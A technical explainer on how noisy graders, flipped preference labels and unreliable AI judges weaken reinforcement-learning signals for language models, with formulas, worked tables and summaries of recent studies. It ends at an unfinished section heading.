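False positives weaken the training signal more than false negatives do when prompts are hard, and less when prompts are easy. A strict checker that never passes a bad answer but fails 20% of good ones keeps 0.89 of the signal when 5% of outputs are good, and 0.41 when 95% are. For a lenient checker that passes every good answer but also 20% of bad ones, these figures are reversed. A developer with mostly hard prompts should therefore give false positives more weight than J does, since J counts both errors equally.

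Grading errors have a different effect if a developer skips GRPO and trains the model to imitate the answers that pass. With the same faulty grader, 30% of the passing answers are good on the hardest prompt, 89% on the middling one and 99% on the easiest. Wrongly failing good answers on easy prompts then does little harm, because plenty of good ones remain. Hard prompts are still a problem, because most of the passing answers can be bad.

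*Noise-corrected GRPO* measured the error rates of three real reward models after converting their continuous scores into pass/fail verdicts. The researchers set aside 20% of the training problems, made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and counted each model's wrong verdicts. The last three columns below are calculated from those error rates using the formula.

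| Reward model and task | FPR | FNR | J | Survives at 5% good | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The two mathematics graders have similar J values, but on hard prompts AceMath keeps two and a half times as much signal as the other because it almost never passes a wrong answer. These rates may not carry over exactly to training, where the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes and may be easier or harder to spot than an altered number.

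All of these calculations assume fixed error rates. For Cai and colleagues, this means that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the prompt or anything else about the answer. They acknowledge that a judge that can be fooled by stock phrases breaks this assumption. In such cases they treat the two rates as averages, and the formulas leave some bias uncorrected.

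Fixed error rates also poorly describe a grader that gives a noisy score and passes whatever exceeds a cut-off. Haider and Stephens (2020), in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables*, compared the earnings that 8,031 single Americans reported in a survey with their tax records, and checked how well the survey identified who earned less than a given threshold. At a threshold that 39.1% of people truly fell below, the survey had an FPR of 0.068 and an FNR of 0.072. At a higher threshold, with 87.2% below it, the FPR was 0.149 and the FNR was 0.016. Most mistakes involve people close to the threshold, and when nearly everyone is below it, only a small share of those below are close to it.

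This reduces the loss at the extremes. If the first pair of rates had also applied at the higher threshold, the correlation between survey and truth would have dropped from 0.86 to 0.74. With the actual rates it is 0.85. So if "good" means good enough on a continuous scale, as it might for essays, a judge with a cut-off may lose less on easy and hard prompts than the first table implies. The same doesn't apply to a mathematics checker that misreads unusual notation, because its mistakes don't depend on how close an answer is to a threshold.

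### Flipped preference labels

Annotators often compare two answers instead of grading each one. To turn comparisons into rewards, developers usually rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward and sets the probability P that people prefer the first answer by the difference between the two rewards:

reward gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

The gap between two answers' scores is measured in log-odds. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 2.20 means people choose the better answer 90% of the time. A reward model trained on many labelled pairs learns gaps that reproduce the observed frequencies.

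Now suppose that a random share ε of the labels gets flipped, through careless clicks or a bug in the data pipeline. The first answer gets the label "preferred" if the annotator preferred it and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred the other and the label flipped:

P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = **ε + (1 − 2ε)P**

This is the pass/fail equation with both error rates equal to ε, so J = 1 − 2ε. The probability moves linearly towards one half, but the reward gap shrinks nonlinearly because the log-odds curve is steep near 0 and 1. The table uses ε = 0.2.

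| True P | True reward gap | P after flips | Learned reward gap | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

With ε = 0.2, close pairs keep nearly 1 − 2ε = 60% of their gap. Clear-cut pairs lose a larger share, and the gap between two answers compared directly can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, even if everyone agrees which is better. A slightly harmful answer and a catastrophic one can therefore end up with similar penalties relative to a good answer.

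The compressed gaps also don't add up. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the true gap is 2.20 for each of those pairs and 4.39 between A and C. After the flips, the labels imply gaps of 1.05 for each adjacent pair and 1.34 between A and C, and no set of three rewards fits all of them. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit puts A 0.82 above B and 1.64 above C. The adjacent pairs then keep only 37% of their true gap, so how much of its gap a pair loses depends on what else is in the dataset.

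If the flip rate ε is below one half, the majority label for each pair stays correct, so with enough data, flips need not change the ranking. But learning the ranking takes more labels. For a close pair, ε = 0.2 shrinks the gap to 60% of its true size while the sampling error stays about the same, so measuring the gap with the same relative precision takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels.

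Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the labelled pairs and treats a multiple of the change in the model's own log-probabilities as the reward:

reward gap = β × (change in log π for the preferred answer − change in log π for the other)

Here the changes are relative to the model before training, and the developer sets the constant β. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that flips move the preference probability of DPO's best solution from P to P + (1 − 2P)ε, which is the same formula with its terms rearranged. The compression therefore directly affects the model's behaviour. With β = 0.1 and P = 0.9, clean labels would shift the log-odds between the two answers by 22, and labels with 20% flips by only 10.5. Liang and colleagues also point out that DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose label contradicts the model's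 current ranking. Once the model ranks most pairs correctly, many of those pairs have flipped labels.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how flips affect reward models by swapping labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 training pairs. The average reward gap on unaltered test pairs fell by half when 16.3% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were swapped for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts this halving at 25% for close pairs and about 19% for pairs with P = 0.9. The smaller model's result roughly matches the formula, but the larger model's swap rate is higher than the formula predicts for any pair. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. One pass through the data may also have been too little for the gaps to reach the values that the formula assumes.

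Swapping labels had little effect on accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. This would be expected if swaps mostly shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, and it makes accuracy a poor way to detect this kind of noise.

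In reports of label noise, "50% noise" can mean two different things. It can mean that half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information, and in Wu's experiment accuracy then fell to chance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead uses it to mean that half the labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, some of which are right by luck. For two-way labels, this gives ε = 0.25. The reward model in that paper still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.804 at 25% noise and 0.532 when every label was arbitrary.

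### How often annotators disagree

A realistic value of ε can be judged from the disagreement researchers usually report, which has been high in recent studies. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement about law than about the arts. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three annotators compared replies in emotional conversations, and pairs of annotators agreed on 57.6% of comparisons on average, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Participants in Wu's study matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time.

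*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) relabelled about 155,000 human comparisons with a language-model judge, which matched the human label in 68.1% of cases. The mismatches could be the judge's mistakes or the human's, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how often either was wrong.

The disagreement rate between two annotators is higher than each one's error rate, because a mistake by either can cause a disagreement. If every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability ε, two annotators disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The experts' 28.6% disagreement rate then corresponds to an ε of about 17%. The rubric paper treats the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of a model trained on these labels, but under these assumptions a perfect model would match a single expert 83% of the time. For the same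 reason, numerical scores correlate better with true quality than with a second grading.

The assumption is doubtful, though, because much disagreement isn't error. People have different tastes, and *AttuneBench* attributes its low agreement to real differences in preference. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts disagreement about close pairs. If people choose the better answer only 60% of the time, the reward model needs the 40% of labels that go the other way to learn that the gap is small. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model. Although 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels, the trend being tested kept its form, with a slightly looser fit. It would have been a mistake to use 0.336 as ε in the flip formula.

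A less careful annotator's errors may not resemble random flips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates such an annotator by doubling the "temperature" of the choice, which halves every reward gap. A pair that the annotator used to label correctly 90% of the time is then labeled correctly 75% of the time, close to the 74% that random flips with ε = 0.2 would produce. But a pair at 99% drops only to 91%, whereas the same flips would lower it to 79%. Because every gap shrinks by the same factor, the gap between A and C still equals the A-to-B gap plus the B-to-C gap, and rescaling the rewards restores the original gaps.

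Software that searches for bad labels doesn't give a more reliable estimate of how many there are. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Such a tool can't distinguish a careless label from one that reflects an unusual preference, or from a correct one that the model gets wrong.

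A single ε may not fit every pair. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes one known flip rate for the whole dataset, while *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary from one example to the next. Pan and colleagues argue for the second approach because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If extra mistakes fall mainly on close pairs, those pairs lose their gap while clear-cut pairs keep most of theirs, which reverses the pattern in the table. In an extreme test, Wu swapped all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which nearly eliminated the learned signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

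## What random grading error does to trained models

The formulas so far describe one selection or one expected update. Training consists of thousands of updates, and each one changes the outputs that the next one learns from. A signal cut to 70% of its size might therefore produce 70% of the improvement, or it might produce all of it but take longer. Researchers disagree about whether random error changes where training ends up. One group derives that it slows training but doesn't change the end point whenever J (1 − FPR − FNR) is above zero. Another proves that the end point is strictly lower. Both groups also trained models on verdicts they had randomly flipped at known rates.

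### Bad outputs die out if J is above zero

Rad and colleagues follow a single number, p, the share of a model's outputs to one prompt that are bad. With small steps and large groups, GRPO changes it at the rate

**dp/dt = −η × (J/σ̃) × p²(1 − p)²**

where η is the learning rate, t counts training steps, and J/σ̃ is the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs. The factor p(1 − p) enters twice, for different reasons. The expected push on the log-odds of a bad output is proportional to p(1 − p), which vanishes when all outputs are alike. A given push on the log-odds then moves a probability of 50% much further than one of 1%, and that brings in the second factor.

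Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above 0, bad outputs die out. If J is 0, the expected change is zero and the model only drifts. If J is below 0, bad outputs take over. The starting point doesn't matter unless p is exactly 0 or 1. For example, a model that never gets a prompt right produces no correct outputs to reinforce, however good the grader is.

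In the full version of the theory, which allows for many kinds of good and bad answers, grading error still changes only how fast the model moves along its path. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

That estimate is too simple, because σ̃ also changes during training. With an error-free grader, the standard deviation of the verdicts shrinks as bad outputs become rare, and dividing by it amplifies the few failures that remain. A grader that fails some good outputs keeps producing failures, so σ̃ never drops below √(FNR(1 − FNR)) and the amplification stops. Rad and colleagues derive that p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² when FNR is zero, but only in proportion to 1/t when it isn't. The table, calculated from their equation, shows how many times as many steps a faulty grader needs as an error-free one, for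 a prompt on which half the outputs are bad at the start. J is 0.7 in every row.

| Grader | To reach 90% good | 99% good | 99.9% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.3, FNR 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FPR 0.1, FNR 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| FPR 0, FNR 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

Even if grading error doesn't change the end point of training, the last few percentage points can take so long that no real run gets there. But the two right-hand columns probably overstate the effect of grading error for small groups. In a group of eight, a lone bad output gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, however rare bad outputs have become. Amplification therefore has a limit even with an error-free grader, and the benefit of using one instead of a faulty grader stops growing.

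### Training on flipped test results

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 problems using GRPO with eight outputs per problem. They treated each output's test-suite result as its true grade, then randomly flipped the grades of individual outputs. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

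| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The change of direction occurs at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The claim about the end point remains untested, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when accuracy was still rising in every run with positive J. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended. For a developer limited to 1,410 steps, a J of 0.7 reduced accuracy by 2.2 points.

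The two runs at J = 0.3 show again that J is not the whole story. False negatives did less damage than false positives, and Rad and colleagues link this to the 1/t and 1/t² tails. But the tails point the other way: the grader without false negatives has the faster one, and it did worse. The advantage gap J/σ̃ explains the result better. When 12.8% of outputs are good, it is 1.56 for the grader that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. The model was weak at these problems, and false positives cost more on hard prompts. (This treats all the problems as equally hard, so it is only a rough check.)

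The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. The advantage gap there is about −0.2, less than a third the size of the gap that produced a gain of 1.8 points, yet the model lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suspect that the limit on output length is the cause. As a model gets worse, it may write longer answers, and the training software gives zero to any answer it cuts off. Those zeros add grading errors that are not random.

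### A penalty for leaving the starting model

The opposing result comes from *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which proves that a noisy grader leads to a strictly worse end point, however long training lasts. The theorem concerns a somewhat different procedure. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Let β be the weight of the penalty and g₀ the share of good outputs before training. Training then settles at the share g for which

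**ln(g / (1 − g)) = ln(g₀ / (1 − g₀)) + J/(βσ̃)**

Reward raises the log-odds of a good output, and the penalty pulls them back harder the further they have moved. When the reward signal is weaker, the two balance at a smaller increase. Without the penalty, g can rise to 1. An error-free grader would have the larger value 1/σ in place of J/σ̃.

Suppose a model starts with 30% good outputs and β is 2, a very heavy penalty. The equation gives an end point of 54% good outputs for an error-free grader. The end point falls to 47% with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, and to 32% with an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5, and more training would not close these gaps.

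Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their equation. For any J above 0, the bad share then settles at a single value between zero and where it started. That value depends on J and approaches zero as the penalty weakens. When the penalty is strong, the total improvement is proportional to J/σ̃, so grading error multiplies the whole gain from training by Jσ/σ̃, the same factor by which it shrinks a single update. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Random error lowers the theoretical end point if the penalty has a fixed weight but doesn't change it if there is no penalty.

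Whether this matters in practice depends on β. The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* set β to 0.01. At that weight, the theorem predicts that training ends with fewer than one bad output in 100 million, even for a grader with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5. Rad and colleagues' version predicts a worse result, because in it the reward's effect weakens faster than the penalty's as the outputs become uniform. With one kind of good answer, one kind of bad answer and the same relative weight, it predicts about 91% good answers for this grader and 99.9% for an error-free one. The measured losses were much larger than either calculation predicts.

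### How accuracy falls as J falls

*Noise-corrected GRPO* trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and flipped an answer checker's verdicts at five pairs of rates. The runs used Dr.GRPO, whose expected update is J times the error-free one. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test problems, judged without flips, after ten passes through 7,473 training problems. None of these runs used the correction method the paper proposes.

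| J | FPR | FNR | Qwen3-0.6B | Loss in points | Llama-3.2-1B | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 71.1% | 3.2 | 60.1% | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.4% | 4.9 | 59.8% | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 65.9% | 8.4 | 53.0% | 12.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 62.2% | 12.1 | 50.2% | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 48.4% | 26.0 | 35.0% | 30.7 |

Accuracy falls for both models each time J is lowered, and fastest at the lowest values of J. The Qwen model loses 12 points as J goes from 1 to 0.3, then another 14 between 0.3 and 0.1. Slower training could produce this pattern. If noise only slowed training by a factor of 1/J, ten passes at J = 0.3 would be equivalent to three error-free passes, and ten at J = 0.1 would be equivalent to one. Accuracy usually climbs steeply at first and then levels off, so losing the last seven of ten passes would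 reduce accuracy less than losing two of the remaining three.

Grading noise does more than slow training. It also makes each update more random, which equations for the expected update leave out. Each prompt had only five outputs. On a prompt where half of the outputs are good, a grader with rates of 0.4 and 0.5 (J = 0.1) has a reliability of about 0.01. The expected signal is a tenth of its error-free size, but matching the precision of an error-free update would take about a hundred times as many outputs, so most of the model's movement in any one step is due to chance.

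The training set-up also contributed. The main runs left out clipping, a standard safeguard that stops an update from pushing an output's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. In a shorter test of 50 steps on the Llama model, ordinary clipping raised accuracy from 51.3% to 57.0% at J = 0.7, from 47.0% to 53.8% at J = 0.5, and from 41.8% to 48.5% at J = 0.3. Much tighter clipping lowered accuracy at all three levels. The short test didn't include training with an error-free grader, which might also have gained from clipping, so it is unclear how much of the loss in the table comes from leaving clipping out. The unclipped runs were 6 to 9 points more accurate after ten passes than after 50 steps, so training with noisy grades was still raising accuracy well after the short test ended.

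J predicts the loss much less well across models. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same paper tested three larger models.

| Model | Error-free | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

At J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The theory doesn't predict such a difference between two models with similar accuracy under error-free grading. Each setting used one fixed random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The Llama model's slightly better result with more noise almost certainly is due to chance. These tables show that a lower J usually means a worse model at the end of a fixed budget, but they don't let a developer predict how much worse.

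Results vary just as widely in other experiments. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the budget is fixed or the objective includes a KL penalty. It describes runs by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a 500-problem version of MATH with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was still positive at 0.4.

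### Flipping a whole group at once

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports much smaller losses. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with three tests each, using GRPO with clipping and no KL penalty. An output's score is the share of tests it passes, except that an answer without a proper code block gets −0.25. Each time a problem came up, the model produced a group of 16 outputs. With a set probability, the researchers flipped all the test results for that group, and otherwise they left them all unchanged.

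The table shows the average score on 90 held-out problems, measured with the real tests at two fixed points late in training. The model scored 0.487 before training. J is again 1 minus twice the flip rate.

| Flip rate | J | Runs | Late score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
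| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The estimated loss at a flip rate of 20% is only 0.6 points, but the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs. All the runs were scored on the same 90 problems, so there is more uncertainty about how the models would do on new ones. Plesner and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe level of error. The interval at 50% extends beyond any possible score because the final scores of the four runs differed so much.

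The runs at 50% also show how some training signal can remain when J is zero. The flips did not affect the penalty for a missing code block, so the models could still learn to format their answers properly. Their best scores during training averaged 0.599, well above the starting point, before performance collapsed late in training.

At 40% grading error, the model solved problems less consistently but could still solve about as many. Its first-attempt success rate peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for error-free training, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts peaked at 89.4% in both cases. These figures come from only two runs per setting. They are consistent with the noisy signal being slow to concentrate the model's outputs on solutions it can already find.

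A smaller trial on graduate-level science questions gave similar results. From a starting score of 0.540, the best score was 0.600 with error-free grading and 0.603 with a 30% flip rate. Each condition had one run.

Model size, task, clipping and the missing penalty may all help explain why these losses are much smaller than those in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The structure of the errors is another likely reason. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping test results at the same 10% rate. The scores below come from the last checkpoint common to all runs.

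| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (error-free) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every test result for all 16 outputs | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all 16 outputs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All of one output's test results | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each test result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less damage than errors that affected single outputs. This difference appears in both models, but most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the order of settings within each kind of error means little.

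For example, suppose one of 16 outputs graded pass/fail is good. With error-free verdicts, its advantage is +3.87 and each bad output's is −0.26. If all the verdicts flip together, the good output becomes the only failure, and every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. At a flip rate of 10%, one group in ten trains the model in exactly the wrong direction, and the good output's average advantage is 80% of its error-free value. This fraction is J.

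If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, then on average 1.5 of the 15 bad outputs pass. The good output usually still passes, but the additional passes make it stand out less and increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The good output's average advantage falls to 2.28, or 59% of the error-free value. Whole-group flips avoid this further loss because reversing every verdict leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The factor is therefore Jσ/σ̃ for independent errors and J for whole-group flips.

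In these experiments, the correctly graded problems also easily outweighed a reversed group. Each batch contained 48 problems, most of them graded correctly, and a problem reversed on one occasion was usually graded correctly on the next. A grader that reversed the same problems every time would keep training the model toward wrong answers to them. Wrong reference answers, which *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes from errors in the checker, cause this kind of repeated error.

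Even when errors affect whole groups, the FPR and FNR don't determine how much signal remains. In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues made one random decision per group. In another, they made two random decisions per group. One could fail every output that deserved to pass, and the other could pass every output that deserved to fail. If only one of these happens, every output gets the same verdict and the group provides no signal. If both happen, every verdict is reversed. With an FPR and an FNR of 0.2, the two designs affect the verdicts in each group as follows.

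| Effect on the group's advantages | One decision | Two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 64% |
| Reversed | 20% | 4% |
| No signal | 0% | 32% |
| Average signal kept | 60% | 60% |

The average signal is the same, but its variance is half as large in the two-decision design, because many groups give no signal instead of a reversed one. Swapping FPR and FNR in that design changes nothing, since either mistake alone removes the group's signal. Plesner and colleagues ran 25 combinations of the two rates and note that their results therefore cannot show which kind of error is worse. The coding runs by Rad and colleagues can, because they flipped grades output by output.

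Real graders seem to make errors of both kinds. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined answers from Qwen2.5 models and found that a grader's errors on outputs to the same prompt were substantially dependent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among the errors on eight outputs. Such errors may mostly cause a whole group to be marked right or a whole group to be marked wrong, which would waste computation more than it would mislead the model. The evidence for dependence is indirect, because a hard prompt can produce many grading errors in one group even if the errors are independent.

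## Measuring reliability by grading the same outputs again

In the experiments above, researchers knew the error rates because they had introduced the errors themselves. A developer with a real grader has to estimate λ, usually by grading the same outputs again and measuring how much the scores change. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to grade and what to hold fixed. A careless choice can produce an estimate of 0.9 when λ is actually 0.5.

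1. Take prompts from the training set and sample several outputs for each from the current model, with the same sampling settings as in training.
2. Decide what may differ between one grading and the next: only the judge's random seed, or also its instructions, or the judge itself.
3. Grade every output at least twice under those conditions, and don't let any grader see an earlier score.
4. Split the variance of the scores into a part between prompts, a part between outputs to the same prompt, and a part between gradings of the same output.
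5. Divide the second part by the sum of the second and third. This is the λ that matters for training.

Repeated grading measures a grader's reliability only if the outputs stay fixed, because sampling a new output for each grading adds variation that doesn't come from the grader. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of automated examinations on students' code, a language model graded 50 exam transcripts five times each, and the repeated scores had a reliability of 0.978. When students sat a second exam with fresh questions, their two scores correlated at only 0.31. The second figure also reflects changes in the questions and the students' answers, so it is a poor measure of the grader's reliability.

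### Pooled and within-prompt reliability

Suppose the variance in true quality is 4 between prompts, because some are much harder than others, and 0.5 between outputs to the same prompt. The error variance is also 0.5. A developer who puts all the outputs in one pile and correlates two gradings gets

pooled reliability = (4 + 0.5) / (4 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.9

Among outputs to the same prompt, the figure is

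within-prompt reliability = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

The pooled figure partly reflects the grader's ability to score answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones, but best-of-n and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt. From the pooled λ = 0.9, we would expect best-of-n to keep 95% of the gain from an error-free grader, but it actually keeps 71%.

It is possible to convert one figure into the other. If w is the share of the score variance that lies within prompts, then

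within-prompt reliability = 1 − (1 − pooled reliability) / w

Here w is 1/5, so the reliability within prompts is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* for rewards based on a checklist of criteria. With eight outputs per prompt, it was 16% on medical prompts and 18% on science prompts. At 16%, a pooled reliability of 0.9 corresponds to only 0.38 within prompts, and 0.98 corresponds to 0.88. When the share is this small, a pooled coefficient has to be very close to 1 to indicate that the rewards are reliable enough for training.

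The same trap affects comparisons with reference labels. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. About 74% of the variance in its scores lay between prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 within prompts, and picking the top-scored answer captured only 21% of the gain from perfect selection. (The answers came from several differently set-up models, so they may have differed more than samples from a single model would.)

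### Reliability changes as the model trains

If training removes the worse answers, the remaining ones are more alike, and λ falls even though the grader is as good as before. If the within-prompt variance in quality in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.1, within-prompt reliability drops from 0.5 to 0.17. Pooled reliability only drops from 0.90 to 0.89, so a developer tracking only pooled reliability would miss the problem.

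GRPO bases its updates on each score's distance from the group mean, so, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, the noise that matters is each output's error minus the group's average error. With normal errors and a large group, an output whose true quality is one standard deviation above its group's average gets a positive advantage 84% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 67% of the time at λ = 0.17.

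The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, ten times. The estimated variance between a model's answers to the same question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.08 for GPT-5.2, and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They expect reinforcement learning to shrink this variance further, but they compared different models and did not follow one model through training.

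The score scale can make the problem worse. On some of the dimensions that *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used to rate discussions, most messages got the same score, so there was little variance from which to estimate a correlation. In the extreme case, a judge gives every output in a group the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that, in GRPO, such a judge adds nothing to the ranking within the group.

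With pass/fail grading, reliability can rise and then fall as the share of a prompt's outputs that are good increases. For the earlier grader, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, λ is 0.20 when 5% of the outputs are good, 0.50 when half are, and 0.13 when 95% are.

Once a developer has measured the error variance, var(E), they can estimate λ between full measurements by tracking the within-prompt score variance, var(S), which training produces anyway, because λ = 1 − var(E)/var(S). If var(E) is 0.5 and var(S) falls from 1.0 to 0.6, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.17. This assumes that var(E) hasn't changed, but a model that starts writing longer or subtler answers may well be harder to grade. The only way to check whether var(E) has changed is to regrade a fresh sample from time to time.

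### What to change between gradings

Anything that differs between the two gradings counts as error, and anything that stays the same counts as quality, so the choice of what to vary can change the measured reliability a lot.

Running the same judge again with a new random seed measures only its sampling noise, which is often small. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three language models each grade 15 Thai bar-exam answers with three seeds at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model repeat itself. Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) was 0.998, 0.945 and 0.877 between runs of the same judge, but about 0.77 between the three judges. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a bigger gap, with a reliability of 0.977 for one judge over three runs and an alpha of 0.627 between two judges.

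*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that rerunning a judge misses the error that comes from changing its instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded a judge's instructions without changing what they asked for, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Researchers disagree about how far the rewording should go. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, allow only typos, line breaks and synonyms, because they regard a full rewrite as a new measuring instrument. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* treats the wording as one draw from many possible wordings, and calculates that three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

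For the formulas in the earlier sections, the replicate should vary whatever varies from one output to the next during training. A language-model judge usually keeps the same instructions for a whole run, so only the seed should change. Any effect of the wording recurs in every update and doesn't average out. Changing the wording or the judge is still useful, but it measures persistent error, the part of the apparent quality that depends on one particular wording or judge. Human labels usually come from many annotators, so the natural replicate is a label from a second annotator. Asking the same person twice would leave out the differences between people, and the person might remember the first answer.

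*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors that vary in actual use. In the paper's applications, one or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of judge.

### From repeated gradings to λ

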